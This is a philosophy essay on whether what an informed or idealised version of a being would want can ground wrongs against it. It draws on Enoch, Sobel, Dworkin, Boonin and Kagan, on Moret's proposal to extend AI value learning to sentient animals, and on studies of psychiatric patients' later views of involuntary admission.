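The argument depends mainly on step 5, which Enoch defends by going through the alternatives. He grants for the sake of argument that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but says that a theory needs more in its favour than matching the right answers, since countless theories could do that. David Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure what is good for them try to imagine their options more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that they are finding out about values that exist independently of their responses. He adds that the thoughts that draw philosophers to such theories favour actual desires. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to suit or engage her, and it has to engage her as she actually is. On this view, theorists who start from actual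 responses and idealise only when the answers come out wrong are making an ad hoc repair.

Ada's case makes the challenge awkward for endorsement accounts. The natural reason to trust Ada+ over Ada is that Ada+ can see that measles is worse than a needle. But if measles is worse whatever anyone's verdict, Ada+'s verdict is only reliable evidence of that fact and doesn't make it true.

In his 2009 reply, Sobel accepts that idealisation tracks facts, but he says they are facts about what the options would be like, not facts about value. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and run the test double-blind, so that even its designer doesn't know what answer to hope for. Each precaution is meant to let her taste the flavours as they really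 are, and none presupposes that one flavour is the right one to prefer.

The same purpose explains why informed desires have authority. If a person would lose a desire on understanding its object accurately, then they desire the object as they falsely imagine it and, in a sense, not the object itself. Alfred's concern for Doggo is like this, since he cares about a puppy that can be happy. A theorist who thinks that getting what you want is good for you therefore has a reason, within her own theory, to ask whether you really want this object.

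Sobel also denies that actual desires are the default. Enoch's version of the default would give authority to all of a person's actual desires, including those she feels alienated from, so it seems ill-suited to keeping her good from being alien to her. He also finds it implausible that theorists who appeal to fully informed desires designed the procedure to get the answers they wanted. Critics commonly complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, which would make the procedure a poor choice for anyone seeking a particular result.

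Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself demands some idealisation of our attitudes, though not the kind that most subjectivists defend. A comparison with colour may offer another reply to Enoch. Norlin describes a standard account on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. If this is right, yellowness depends on our responses, but we still don't judge a car's colour by how it looks under an orange street lamp. So a fact can depend on our responses even though only responses under the right conditions count. However, the right conditions for colour are roughly those in which people ordinarily look at things, whereas nobody has ever been in the conditions that define Ada+.

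I think Sobel's reply succeeds, but it justifies less idealisation than an endorsement theorist might want. It gives a reason to tell Ada+ what measles and needles are like, but not to make her braver, kinder or a better reasoner than Ada, except where that helps her to see the options accurately. Sobel mentions a second rationale, on which desires that rest on complete and accurate information are simply more rational, but he sets it aside as foreign to what subjectivists have had in mind. He also accepts that an idealisation loses his preferred rationale to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast. The problem of the many lives therefore returns, because where no mind could form the forecast, nothing gives S+'s verdict its authority.

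### Agreements nobody made

A defender who gives up on well-being could appeal to consent instead. The most famous objection to that appeal comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that rational people would choose them if they were temporarily ignorant of their own tastes, talents and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one.

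Ronald Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but another refuses because he knows he is going to win. He may well be someone who would have agreed to throw it in if the possibility had been raised before the game. But he didn't agree, and claiming that he would have is only a way of saying that the proposal is fair and sensible. If he could show that it isn't, the claim about what he would have agreed to would give him no further reason to accept it.

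In another example, Dworkin doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth, and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example is less of a problem for the endorsement account than it first appears, because only the ignorant version of Dworkin would agree to the sale. His informed version objects, as S+ would.

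His one exception is harder for a *retrospective* account. Dworkin accepts that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may need to ask whether he would consent to a transfusion. If he would, that helps to justify the transfusion even if he later has a religious conversion and condemns it. This is because his will "was inclined towards the decision" at the time, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. If S+ looks back with the convert's values, she objects to something that Dworkin thinks the doctor can justify. The convert needn't have learned anything about blood. His values have changed, and an account that appeals to better information should not count that change as a gain in information.

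Dworkin does not reject all hypothetical reasoning. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that both philosophers use it in their theories of justice. In a later exchange, Enoch makes the difficulty more precise with a dilemma based on Jeremy Waldron's distinction between consent theories that appeal to a person's *will* and those that appeal to her *reasons*. If hypothetical consent matters because it engages her will, it seems useless, since her will was never engaged. If it matters because it shows that she has good reasons, it faces the Transitivity Argument.

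Enoch responds by appealing to nonalienation, since a person's deep commitments can matter even when she has not exercised her will. In a later article, he also bases the importance of actual consent on autonomy, arguing that a more autonomous life is, other things being equal, a better one.

This lets us sort the cases he starts from. In one, you are about to step onto an unstable bridge, and I grab you because we share no language and I can't explain in time. Presumably you are deeply committed to staying alive and care very little about using this bridge, so your hypothetical consent carries real weight. In another, a citizen refuses to accept the state's authority but would accept it if he were rational. None of his own commitments may lead him to agree. In that case, the argument for the state's authority rests entirely on the reasons a rational person would have, and his hypothetical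 consent plays no part. Ada's case is closer to the bridge case if the injection serves something she cares about, such as not being ill on her birthday, and closer to the state case if we have to supply that concern for her.

Derek Parfit openly appealed to reasons. According to the Consent Principle in *On What Matters* (2011), it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent, if they knew the relevant facts and had the power to choose how we treat them. Suppose falling wreckage is about to kill one stranger and crush another's leg, and a rescuer can prevent only one of these harms. Parfit thinks that the person who stands to lose the leg could rationally consent to the rescue of the other. She could also rationally refuse. The principle requires only that she *could* consent, so it allows the rescue even if she would refuse, whereas on the endorsement schema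 the rescuer wrongs her if her informed version *would* object.

Enoch's watch example is not a problem for Parfit's version, because Parfit thinks that what a person could rationally agree to depends on reasons that do not come from her desires. Sobel lists him as agreeing with Enoch about idealisation. But the verdict is then a sign of those reasons, and the endorsement theorist wanted it to be more than a sign. Under Parfit's principle, it also makes no difference whether a refusal expresses one of the person's deep commitments, which seemed to be what mattered in the case of the Christian Scientist.

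### From a person's good to her moral status

Railton's *Facts and Values* is concerned with generic or non-moral goodness, the kind at issue in arguments about what someone's good consists in. A conclusion about how to treat someone also requires the premise that others have a reason to promote or respect that person's good. With that premise, a full-information theory can support a claim that some treatment is bad for S and to that extent wrongs her. It cannot use the same premise to show that S has moral status, because the premise already assumes that her good matters to others.

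Widening the range of desires doesn't change this. Sobel (1998) describes a model of moral consideration that doesn't distinguish preferences connected to a person's well-being from others, such as those that come from team spirit, patriotism or morality. That would suit an endorsement theorist who wants S+ to be able to object on behalf of S's religion as well as her health. But the model is about which of a person's preferences to consider, and leaves open whose preferences to consider.

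The consent theories are in the same position. Dworkin's exception and Enoch's account concern what may be done to patients and pedestrians who already count. Parfit's principle needs some prior restriction on whom it covers. A stone could not rationally consent to anything, so if the principle covered stones, it would be wrong to kick one and equally wrong to leave it alone.

The most promising route to status goes through interests. Combine DeGrazia and Millum's tighter definition of moral status with a full-information theory of what interests are:

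1. A being has moral status only if it has interests.
2. Something is in a being's interest because a suitably informed version of it would want that thing for it.
3. So a being has moral status only if it has an informed version that would want something for it.

If we add that there is no good reason to disregard any being's interests, then an informed version wanting something for the being is enough for moral status as well. The endorsement theorist can then argue for a version of the status claim from premises that people hold for other reasons.

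It is less clear that the argument makes the *verdict* the ground of Ada's moral considerability. On Sobel's defence, Ada+'s wants have authority over Ada's good because they are Ada's own wants, corrected for her mistakes about the options. The idealisation starts from what Ada cares about, or would care about if she tried it, and improves her understanding of those things. So if Ada counts because of what Ada+ wants for her, she seems to count ultimately because things matter to her, or could. A sentientist will say that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. The endorsement theorist may deny this, but her account still requires the being to have concerns of some kind, because otherwise there is nothing to idealise.

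## Whether infants, animals and objects have an informed version

Suppose a hen in a battery cage turns into a person who can talk and remembers the cage. She comes to your door and asks how you justify having bought the eggs.

It is hard to think of a good answer. You could say that you never expected a hen to come and ask, but she may reply that your expectations have nothing to do with what happened to her. You could say that you thought hens felt nothing, but that would excuse you only if you had good reason to be nearly certain of it. Someone who fires a gun into the ceiling for fun, thinking the flat upstairs is probably empty, has no excuse when the bullet hits a tenant.

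Now suppose a man tells you that he used to be a rock, and objects that you kicked him along a path when you were nine. If he claims that it hurt, you can truthfully say that you had no reason to think a rock could be hurt, and a reasonable man would accept that. If he admits that he felt nothing before his transformation, he seems to have no complaint. Yet he is as well informed as the woman, and he objects, looking back, to how you treated him. If the endorsement account requires nothing more, it implies that you wronged him.

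The hen's complaint seems to be her own because she already minded the cage before the transformation. She pushed at the wire, and the transformation gave her words for what was wrong. The rock minded nothing, so the man's objection came entirely from the transformation, which could just as well have produced a man who liked being kicked and thanked you for it. One could also turn the hen into a woman who was grateful for the cage, but only by removing something that was already there in the hen. Neither memory nor physical continuity explains the difference. The hen could still complain if the transformation had erased her memory of the cage and she had learned about it from the farm's records, and we can suppose that the man consists of the same matter as the rock.

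### Boonin's ideal desires

David Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion* (2002) is the fullest attempt to ground a right in what a being would want if it understood more. Boonin was writing about the right to life, which goes beyond moral considerability, and he considered what a being would want now rather than what it would approve of later. But like an endorsement theorist, he had to decide how much one can add to a being before the resulting desires stop being its own.

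Boonin was responding to an argument by Don Marquis. Killing an adult is wrong, according to Marquis, because it deprives her of a valuable future, and a fetus normally has a future of the same kind. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, explains how Boonin resists the conclusion. Boonin agrees that the future matters, but asks in what way it is of value to the being who stands to lose it. His answer is that the being wants it, in a sense that depends on two distinctions:

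- An *occurrent* desire is one that you are consciously entertaining. A *dispositional* desire is one that you have even when you aren't thinking about it, just as you believe that 2 + 2 = 4 all day long. A man in a temporary coma has no occurrent desires, but he still wants, dispositionally, to live.
- An *actual* desire is one that you have. An *ideal* desire is one that you would have if someone corrected your actual desires for missing information, faulty reasoning and the like. A thirsty woman who doesn't know that her water contains poison actually wants to drink it. Her ideal desire is to leave it alone, because she wants to stay alive more than she wants a drink.

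Boonin uses ideal desires to explain why a suicidal teenager has a right to life. The boy has a chemical imbalance so severe that he will never value his future, but without the imbalance he would want to keep that future.

Hyun (2022), in *Pro-Choicers' Persistent Infant Problem*, attacks the view that a human being has basic moral rights if and only if, and because, she has an ideal desire to keep her "future-like-ours", Marquis's term for a future rich in the experiences that people value. Ideal desires are corrections of actual ones, so a being with no actual desires has no ideal desires. This excludes the early fetus, because Boonin holds that a fetus cannot have desires until organised activity begins in its cortex, between 25 and 32 weeks after conception. A newborn qualifies because it wants warmth and milk. It has no thought of its future, but Boonin argues that if it understood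 more, it would want to go on living so that it could enjoy the things it already wants.

Michael Tooley also started from desires in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), but came to the opposite conclusion about newborns. On his view, a being has a right to something only if it can want it, and it can want to continue as a subject of experiences only if it has the concept of such a subject. Newborns lack the concept, so they have no right to life. Tooley made exceptions for people who are unconscious, disturbed or indoctrinated, but they normally have the concept already. Boonin includes among a newborn's idealised desires those it would have if it had the concept. Their disagreement about newborns therefore depends largely on whether teaching a baby what a future is would correct its desires or give it new ones.

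### A baby, a sparrow and a slave

DeGrazia doubts that an informed newborn would want to live. A baby may want a warm feeling to continue and her mother to cuddle her, and she has to stay alive for either to happen. But she also wants her hunger and pain to stop, and death would stop both. DeGrazia suspects that many of a baby's desires are for something to stop, and young babies have no plans that might outweigh these desires.

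One could reply that a hungry baby wants milk, not just an end to hunger, and that an informed baby would know about everything she will enjoy. This seems reasonable, since her future pleasures are like the taste of pineapple to someone who has never tried it. But on this reply, the informed baby wants to live for pleasures she has never had or wanted. A ten-week-old fetus would presumably grow up to enjoy them too, so the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

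DeGrazia also objects that the argument about newborns applies equally well to turtles and sparrows, which also have desires about their experiences and must stay alive to satisfy them. As Boonin uses the word "right", any two beings with a right to life have equally strong ones, so the sparrow's would be as strong as yours. In a passage quoted in Beckwith's *Defending Abortion Philosophically* (2006), Boonin says that an infant's brain has a potential that the brain of a mature cow or pig lacks, so only the infant has a future-like-ours. DeGrazia thinks that a reply of this kind would leave desires with no real role. If the infant differs from the sparrow because of its future, then early fetuses, which have the same future, should have a right to life as well.

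This objection is a little hasty, because Boonin could require both a future of the right kind and a being that wants something. That would exclude the sparrow, which lacks such a future, and the early fetus, which doesn't yet want anything. He would still have to explain why having once wanted a blanket should make so much difference to whether a being may be deprived of a whole human life. The sparrow is not a problem for an account of moral considerability, though, because we can say that an informed sparrow would object to a boy shooting at it with an air rifle without concluding that its life matters as much as the boy's.

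Hyun's counterexample is Alice, a baby born in a coma after a brain injury in the womb. She has never been conscious, but her doctors are certain that she will wake within weeks and recover fully. A fire breaks out in the nursery, and her mother can save either Alice or Bert, who is heavily sedated and will probably die of another condition within a few weeks. Hyun argues that if Bert has rights and Alice has none, her mother must save Bert, which he finds hard to believe. He adds that a doctor could surely use lethal force against someone trying to kill Alice.

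The fire case is weaker evidence than Hyun suggests, because parents have special reasons to save their own children. The attacker case is harder to explain away. Some real babies have also been in something like Alice's position. A few children born before 25 weeks have survived, and on Boonin's view they had no rights at birth. Hyun expects Boonin to reply that Alice is so similar to an early fetus that assuming she has a right to life begs the question about abortion. But Hyun points out that many people are surer that Alice has this right than that fetuses do, so the two assumptions can't be the same.

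A *retrospective* account offers an option that Boonin lacks, because Alice will wake up and at thirty will have plenty of attitudes with which to judge what people did to her in the nursery. But if the attacker kills her, there will be no Alice at thirty, so whether he wronged her would depend on whether he failed. That is an odd thing to say about a baby, though Elizabeth Harman accepts something similar for early fetuses, which on her principle have moral status only if they will go on to become persons.

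Beckwith thinks that desires cannot be the basis of the right to life. One of his examples, from the philosopher Patrick Lee, is a slave whose masters have convinced him that he has no interests and who has never wanted a right to life. Killing the slave for sport would still violate his rights. This isn't much of a problem for Boonin. The slave gets hungry and tired, and his indifference to his own life rests on a lie, so he would want to live if he knew the truth. Beckwith objects that the slave has no earlier desire to live that he could recover, and that society may never be able to rid him of his false beliefs. But the slave's ideal desires are those he would have without the false beliefs, whether or not anyone can remove them.

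In Beckwith's next, better example, the owner of a pregnant slave becomes convinced that Boonin is right and worries about indoctrinating people who already have desires. He hires a scientist to alter the fetus before its cortex is active, so that it will never be able to want liberty or a right to life. The fetus had no desires when the scientist altered it, so on Boonin's view it had no rights to violate. Yet the alteration seems to have seriously wronged it.

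Boonin could say that the victim is the later person. A man who sets a trap in the woods today can wrong a child born next year, even if the child had no rights when he set it. But this answer requires the later person to have something to complain about, which is a bigger problem for the endorsement account than for Boonin. Suppose the altered slave has grown up. She enjoys her food and dislikes the whip. When someone tells her exactly what the scientist did, she is unmoved, because she can't want what he took away. Her informed version will object only if the idealisation restores the capacity she lost as well as giving her more information.

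### Too few beings or too many

We want the idealisation to give the altered slave something she lacks, and we want it to give the rock nothing. This creates a dilemma for the endorsement account:

1. Idealisation either only corrects the attitudes that a being already has, or also supplies attitudes that it lacks.
2. If it only corrects them, a being with no attitudes has no informed version. Alice drops out, and so do the most premature babies. Newborns and hens have informed versions, but these may have no objection to a painless death, because newborns and hens have no attitudes about their futures that could be corrected.
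3. If it supplies whatever a being needs in order to judge, everything has an informed version. The rock has one. So does Anna Karenina, who as a real woman might have a good deal to say to Tolstoy.
4. So the account covers either too few beings or too many.

If we included a rock among the things that matter morally, we could never work out how to treat it. A rock has countless possible informed versions, some of which object to being kicked while others enjoy it, and nothing about the rock gives us a reason to choose one over another.

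An endorsement theorist might accept the shorter list of beings that count. It would be close to the sentientist's list, since Boonin holds that a being that has never been conscious has no desires. It may then be unclear what the informed version contributes to the question of who counts. A theorist who rejects the shorter list needs a principled limit on what the idealisation can add.

### Adding only language and memory

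Perhaps we should construct a being's informed version by adding only language and a memory of what happened to it. A hen with language and memory would say that the wire hurt her feet and that she could not spread her wings. A rock would have nothing to report. The informed version would then put into words what the being already felt.

The problem is that language brings new concepts and attitudes with it. The woman at the door asked how you *justify* the cage, but hens have no idea of justification. She may also resent you, which involves thinking that you should have acted differently. Both came from the transformation, which seems harmless as long as the substance of her complaint, the pain and the confinement, came from the hen. Suppose she objects that breeders made hens lay so many eggs that their bones became brittle. The hen knew nothing about breeders, but she felt the bone break,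 so this still looks like the hen's complaint with an explanation added. If the woman objects that nobody taught her to read when she was a hen, the substance of her complaint seems to come from the transformation, as it did with the rock.

An interpreter also has to decide which of a thing's states are attitudes before translating any of them. A plant turns towards the light and a car runs badly without oil, and one could describe either as wanting something. Some people think that plants have interests because living things have natural purposes. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, replies that a car has an artificial purpose, which seems an equally good or bad reason to say that it has an interest in oil. To exclude the car, we need a criterion for attitudes, and the obvious one is that the being feels them, which is also the sentientist's criterion. An interpreter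 also wouldn't help Alice, who has nothing to put into words while she is in the coma.

### Adding what belongs to the being's nature

Beckwith would probably allow much larger additions, though only to some beings. He defends the "substance view", on which a human being is a rational moral agent by nature from conception, even if she cannot yet exercise any of the relevant capacities, and growing up develops what she already is. An endorsement theorist could borrow this idea and say that a being's informed version is what it would become if its own nature developed without interference and it knew the facts. The rock would still have no informed version, but newborns would. So would Alice and the altered slave, because the injury and the scientist blocked something that their natures were directed towards.

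Beckwith supports his view with the case of Bob, who is in a coma and will wake in nine months with his memories and skills permanently gone, so that he will have to learn everything again, as a baby does. Stuart is in the same condition and will take just as long to recover, but he will get his memories and skills back. On Beckwith's reading of Boonin, it would be permissible to kill Bob but not Stuart. Beckwith thinks the difference between the two men is morally irrelevant. He concludes that the kind of being they are protects them both, and that a fetus is the same kind of being. Boonin accepts that a man like Bob does not have the same right to life as you or I. Many people will find this hard to believe, but Beckwith concedes that his argument eventually rests on intuitions, and thinks the same is true of Boonin's.

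Beckwith also mentions a proposal to clone a person and remove part of the embryo's developing brain, so that the body could grow and supply organs to the person cloned. Most people would find this appalling, and Beckwith infers that the embryo is entitled to a brain even though it has no desires. But the practice could be wrong without wronging the clone, just as vandalising a shrine is wrong without wronging the shrine.

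The appeal to nature does not give the hen an informed version. A hen whose nature develops fully becomes a healthy adult hen, which can't assess how farmers treat hens. So the woman at the door would have no more authority to speak for the hen than the man has to speak for the rock. Even for human beings, the appeal makes the informed version largely unnecessary. If a fetus has a right to life because it is rational by nature, it has that right whatever its mature version would say about being killed.

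### Adding what the being could have been

In *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2016), Shelly Kagan suggested another way to connect a being with a more capable version of itself. He thinks that most people who favour humans over animals are favouring *persons*, roughly beings who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational, rather than their own species. According to a report of his lecture on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, nobody thinks that Superman matters less because he belongs to a different species.

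This creates a puzzle about humans with cognitive impairments so severe that they are not, and cannot become, persons, since most people think they matter more than animals with similar minds. Kagan proposes that they are *modal persons*, meaning that they could have been persons if their early development had gone differently, and that this raises their moral status. He calls the view "modal personism" and says he isn't confident that it can be adequately defended.

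Kagan uses the possibility that a being could have been a person to decide how much it counts, and has held that this possibility can raise a being's status only if its actual capacities already give it some. An endorsement theorist might go further and say that any being that could have been a person has an informed version.

DeGrazia doubts that what someone might have been is relevant to his moral status. A team's supporters may regret a missed field goal more if the kicker would normally have made it than if the attempt was hopeless, but the team gets no points either way. DeGrazia also compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, who will never be conscious. One infant's condition was caused by an accident in the womb. The other's was caused by his genetic constitution, without which, we can assume, he could not have existed. Modal personism implies that the first infant has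 the higher moral status, because only he could have been a person. DeGrazia finds this implausible, which seems right.

The field goal need not threaten every endorsement account, even though they all depend on what a being *would* say, because some facts about what would happen depend on how a thing is now. A glass on a shelf is fragile because its present structure means that it would break if it fell. The hen's objection is similar, because she would object on the basis of how she actually felt in the cage. Nothing in either infant would lead him to object to anything, and to say that one of them might have objected is to describe a brain that he doesn't have.

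In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan argues that Kagan has trouble saying who the modal persons are. Kagan's official definition leaves out anyone who can still become a person. It therefore counts an anencephalic infant as a modal person but not a healthy newborn, and McMahan finds it impossible to believe that the anencephalic infant has the higher status. Kagan could include potential persons, but then a late fetus, which is close to becoming a person, might have higher status than a severely impaired adult with similar capacities.

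An account that includes potential persons may also include dogs. McMahan imagines inserting a gene sequence that makes new tissue grow in a dog's brain, so that its mind improves noticeably every month and after several years it is a person. A baby's potential comes from within and the dog's from outside, but McMahan thinks this difference is only a matter of degree. Tooley used a similar example in 1972, in which a chemical gives kittens human minds. He thought it would not be seriously wrong to kill an ordinary kitten instead of injecting it, and concluded that this kind of potential gives no right to life.

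Counting dogs as modal persons is a problem for Kagan, who wanted to explain what is special about human beings. Someone who thinks that the hen has a real complaint might welcome that result. But DeGrazia points out that dogs would count as modal persons once the technology became available, and it would be strange if hens gained an informed version when a laboratory learned how to transform them. If a transformation only has to be conceivable, the rock has an informed version too.

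Other philosophers have mostly asked what justifies the view. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer replies that natural law ethicists already defend the idea that someone's interests count for more if typical adults of her species are persons, and that this idea already has an extensive critical literature. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that Kagan can get beyond brute intuition, as he hoped to. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism* is more sympathetic and defends what it presents as the best version of the view, but also raises some problems that it describes as harder to answer.

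### Appointing a trustee

We could let someone else speak for the being rather than transform it into an informed version of itself. Joel Feinberg argued in "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974) that animals can have rights they cannot claim themselves, because a human proxy can claim them on the animal's behalf, as people already do for infants. But according to Feinberg, a thing with no wishes, drives or aims has no interests, so nothing a proxy did could count as acting on its behalf.

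T. M. Scanlon proposed a related theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), on which an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. One could extend the theory to creatures that can't reason by asking which principles a trustee for them could reasonably reject.

One advantage of using a trustee is that nobody has to imagine a hen with opinions about justice or decide whether she would still be the same hen. Another is that the trustee, unlike an impartial observer, must argue from what is at stake for the hen and may not sacrifice it for a greater good.

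However, appointing trustees does not settle which beings should have one. Feinberg says that a being must have interests to qualify, and an endorsement theorist who agrees has adopted the modest account. The verdict is also the trustee's rather than the being's own. A trustee may know exactly what a hen needs even if the hen does not in any sense approve.

### A pig that understood its life

Moret (2023) proposes something close to asking the animals themselves. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* starts from Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a goal Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 for a future artificial superintelligence. Roughly, the superintelligence would try to bring about what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had much longer to consider the matter.

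Moret thinks it is unjustified to consult only humans. If the machine extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it, everyone else's interests would matter only as far as those people turned out to care about them. Animals would be in that position under Yudkowsky's plan. Moret therefore proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, including those that come into existence later.

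The machine would leave the animals unaltered. It would build a detailed model of each mind, upgrade the model with more knowledge and time to think, and act on the preferences that emerged. Moret concedes that squirrels' extrapolated preferences might be weird and that we currently have no idea what they would look like, but he doesn't think this is a reason to exclude squirrels. Squirrels may be unable to reflect on their values, but humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either, so in both cases the upgrades have to supply abilities that the actual being lacks.

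Moret avoids the dilemma because his proposal doesn't use the informed version to determine who counts. He proposes that the machine consult any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He also holds that being sentient is enough to have goals, since sentient beings at least want to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. So every sentient being has goals to extrapolate, unlike the rock. This is again the modest endorsement account, with sentience as the criterion for whom it covers, although Moret is proposing a goal for a machine rather than a theory of what makes things good.

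The upgraded squirrel might not represent the original squirrel's interests. Yudkowsky worries that animals' extrapolated wishes might be bad for us, and one might fear that predators would favour violence. Moret answers that the wishes of their potential victims would count very heavily against violence. But he also expects the upgraded models to be more cooperative than the original beings and to have better justified ethical views. A squirrel that reasons well about ethics might accept that foresters should cull squirrels to protect young trees, which could be the right view but would leave the original squirrel without an advocate.

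If we imagine improving the animal itself, a pig that came to understand its life would probably still be the same pig in one sense. DeGrazia argues that if a dog could not survive becoming a person, then you were never a newborn, since newborns aren't persons either. The enhanced dog would continue the same biological life and have the same basic capacity for consciousness.

Moret also relies on conditions that Nick Bostrom and others proposed for preserving psychological identity. The change should be gradual, and the animal should continue to use its old capacities. It should also retain its memories, many of its basic desires and many of its relationships. A human undergoing enhancement should freely choose each step, but a pig can't, so its enhancement should at least not undermine its control over its life.

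The pig's concerns have to survive as well as its identity, since the man at the door may be the same individual as the rock. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard objects to thinking of a dog as a human being without rationality, because a dog is a functional unity with its own way of life. If Korsgaard is right, we should also be careful about adding rationality to a pig. The result may not be a pig who can also reason, since it might no longer care about wallowing or the company of other pigs.

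On Moret's plan, the actual pig never changes, so what matters is whether the objections of her modelled informed version start from what the pig minded. Some clearly do. If the pig strained against the bars of a stall too small to turn round in, her informed version's objection to the stall is the pig's objection, however clever that version has become. If the informed version thinks wallowing is beneath her, we can follow Railton and ask what that version would want for a pig who loves mud.

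Slaughter is a harder case. If a slaughterman stuns the pig without warning, she never minds dying. Her informed version knows about the summers she would have had and may object strongly, but only because she has been given the concept of a future. Boonin gives the newborn's informed version the same concept. He can say that the pig's future is poorer than the baby's, and he may be right, but that affects only how much she has to lose. If the desire a baby would have after learning what a future is still counts as the baby's, it is hard to see why the pig's would not count as hers.

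## Approval given after the event

We can't ask a pig what it thinks of its stall, so we have to imagine what an informed version of it would say. With people, we can often wait and ask them later. A psychiatric patient who fights her admission in March may have a settled opinion of it by June, and doctors, parents and philosophers have all appealed to such later opinions to justify overriding someone's present wishes. For an endorsement theorist, a person's actual later opinion looks like the best evidence we could hope to get of what an informed version of that person would say.

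### Betting on later agreement

In section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls treats paternalism as a kind of insurance. Rational people know that they might be too young, too ill or too badly hurt to look after their own good, so they would authorise others to act for them in that event. Those others may intervene only if the person's reason or will is evidently absent or has failed. They must go by the person's more settled aims or, if nobody knows them, by the things that anyone can be presumed to want. They must also be able to argue that once the person develops or recovers his rational powers, he will accept their decision and agree that they did the best thing for him.

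Rawls did not think that later acceptance was enough to justify a treatment. He says it would be wrong to put a sane adult through a psychological process that converted him to another religion against his will, even if he then held the new faith sincerely. The man's approval would be a product of the treatment, and his reason had not failed before it.

In "Paternalism" (1972), Gerald Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. The wager relies on what he called "future-oriented consent", which concerns what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now. Ada's father makes this wager when he holds her still for the vaccine.

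If Ada grows up to resent the vaccination for reasons that nobody could have foreseen, her father still did what a reasonable father would do. Likewise, a man who beats his daughter on a whim does not become innocent if she decides at thirty that it toughened her up. Each father's guilt seems to depend on whether he had good grounds to expect approval, not on whether he got it. Later approval is not a kind of consent, despite Dworkin's phrase, and neither was Ada+'s approval. Ada can forgive her father at thirty, but forgiveness presupposes that he did something wrong.

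An endorsement theorist can accept much of this by separating blame from wronging. On this view, the unlucky father wronged Ada, because Ada+ objects, but he is not to blame, because he had every reason to think Ada+ wouldn't object. The second father is to blame whatever his daughter says. Whether he also wronged her is a more awkward question, and the answer depends on whether her informed version would agree with her.

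The psychiatrist Alan Stone applied the same idea to mental hospitals in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). He proposed letting hospitals treat someone against her will if doctors can reliably diagnose a severe illness, expect it to cause her major distress, and have a treatment to offer. The illness must also impair her ability to decide about the treatment, and the treatment must be one that a reasonable person would accept. Stone called this the "thank you" theory because he expected patients treated on these terms to be grateful eventually. Researchers can check this prediction fairly directly by asking the patients, unlike most predictions that parents make.

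### What detained patients say later

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them admitted involuntarily, within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a month after discharge, when the patients were back in the community and under no legal compulsion, the researchers interviewed 270 of the 433 again. They could not find most of the others.

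Of 64 patients who had said on admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 moved in the opposite direction. These totals support Stone less than they seem to, because two in five of the patients who denied needing hospital had gone in voluntarily, and they were more likely to change their minds. Stone's theory is about patients who denied needing hospital and were committed, and his prediction failed for most of them, since 61% still denied needing it.

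Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, asked involuntary patients in eleven European countries to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted anything above 5 as approval. After one month 55% approved, and after three months 63% did. Approval at three months ranged from 46% in the Swedish city of Örebro to 86% in Naples, though only 54 Swedish patients answered. Some differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, sex and living situation.

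The 63% is not the share who changed their minds, because some detained patients agree from the start that they need to be in hospital. Gardner's figures imply that roughly half of the committed patients in the American study did. An endorsement theorist asking whether approval can outweigh a refusal should look at the patients who refused.

Missing patients are another concern. Of 4,651 eligible patients in the European study, 728 absconded or left hospital before they could be interviewed, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. That left 2,326, of whom 1,497 gave a rating at three months. The people known to have approved make up about a fifth of those who were eligible. Nobody knows what the patients who gave no rating thought, and those who absconded or refused may well be angrier than those who agreed to an interview. At the English site, the patients who took part resembled those who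 didn't in age and diagnosis, but patients who are alike in those respects can still disagree about being detained.

The problem is worse over longer periods. *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients* describes an English cohort with 1,570 eligible patients, of whom 778 agreed to an interview and 396 were still taking part a year later. In a separate analysis of the same cohort, 40% of those 396 thought their admission had been justified. Perhaps approval fades, or these patients were less happy with their admission from the beginning. The English patients in the European study were also among the less approving.

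The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, thought that if a reasonable number of patients who refused admission later approve of it, this suggests that "we may have been right not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal". He denied that the later approval removes the force of the refusal. On this reading, the approval is evidence about the patient at the time, perhaps that her refusal came from the illness and not from anything she cared about, but it doesn't make the admission acceptable retroactively.

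Wertheimer's "reasonable number" makes sense for a lawmaker, who has to choose one rule for everybody. The endorsement account cannot aggregate patients' responses like this. If one patient's informed version objects, another patient's gratitude does not answer that objection.

### Objections put down to illness

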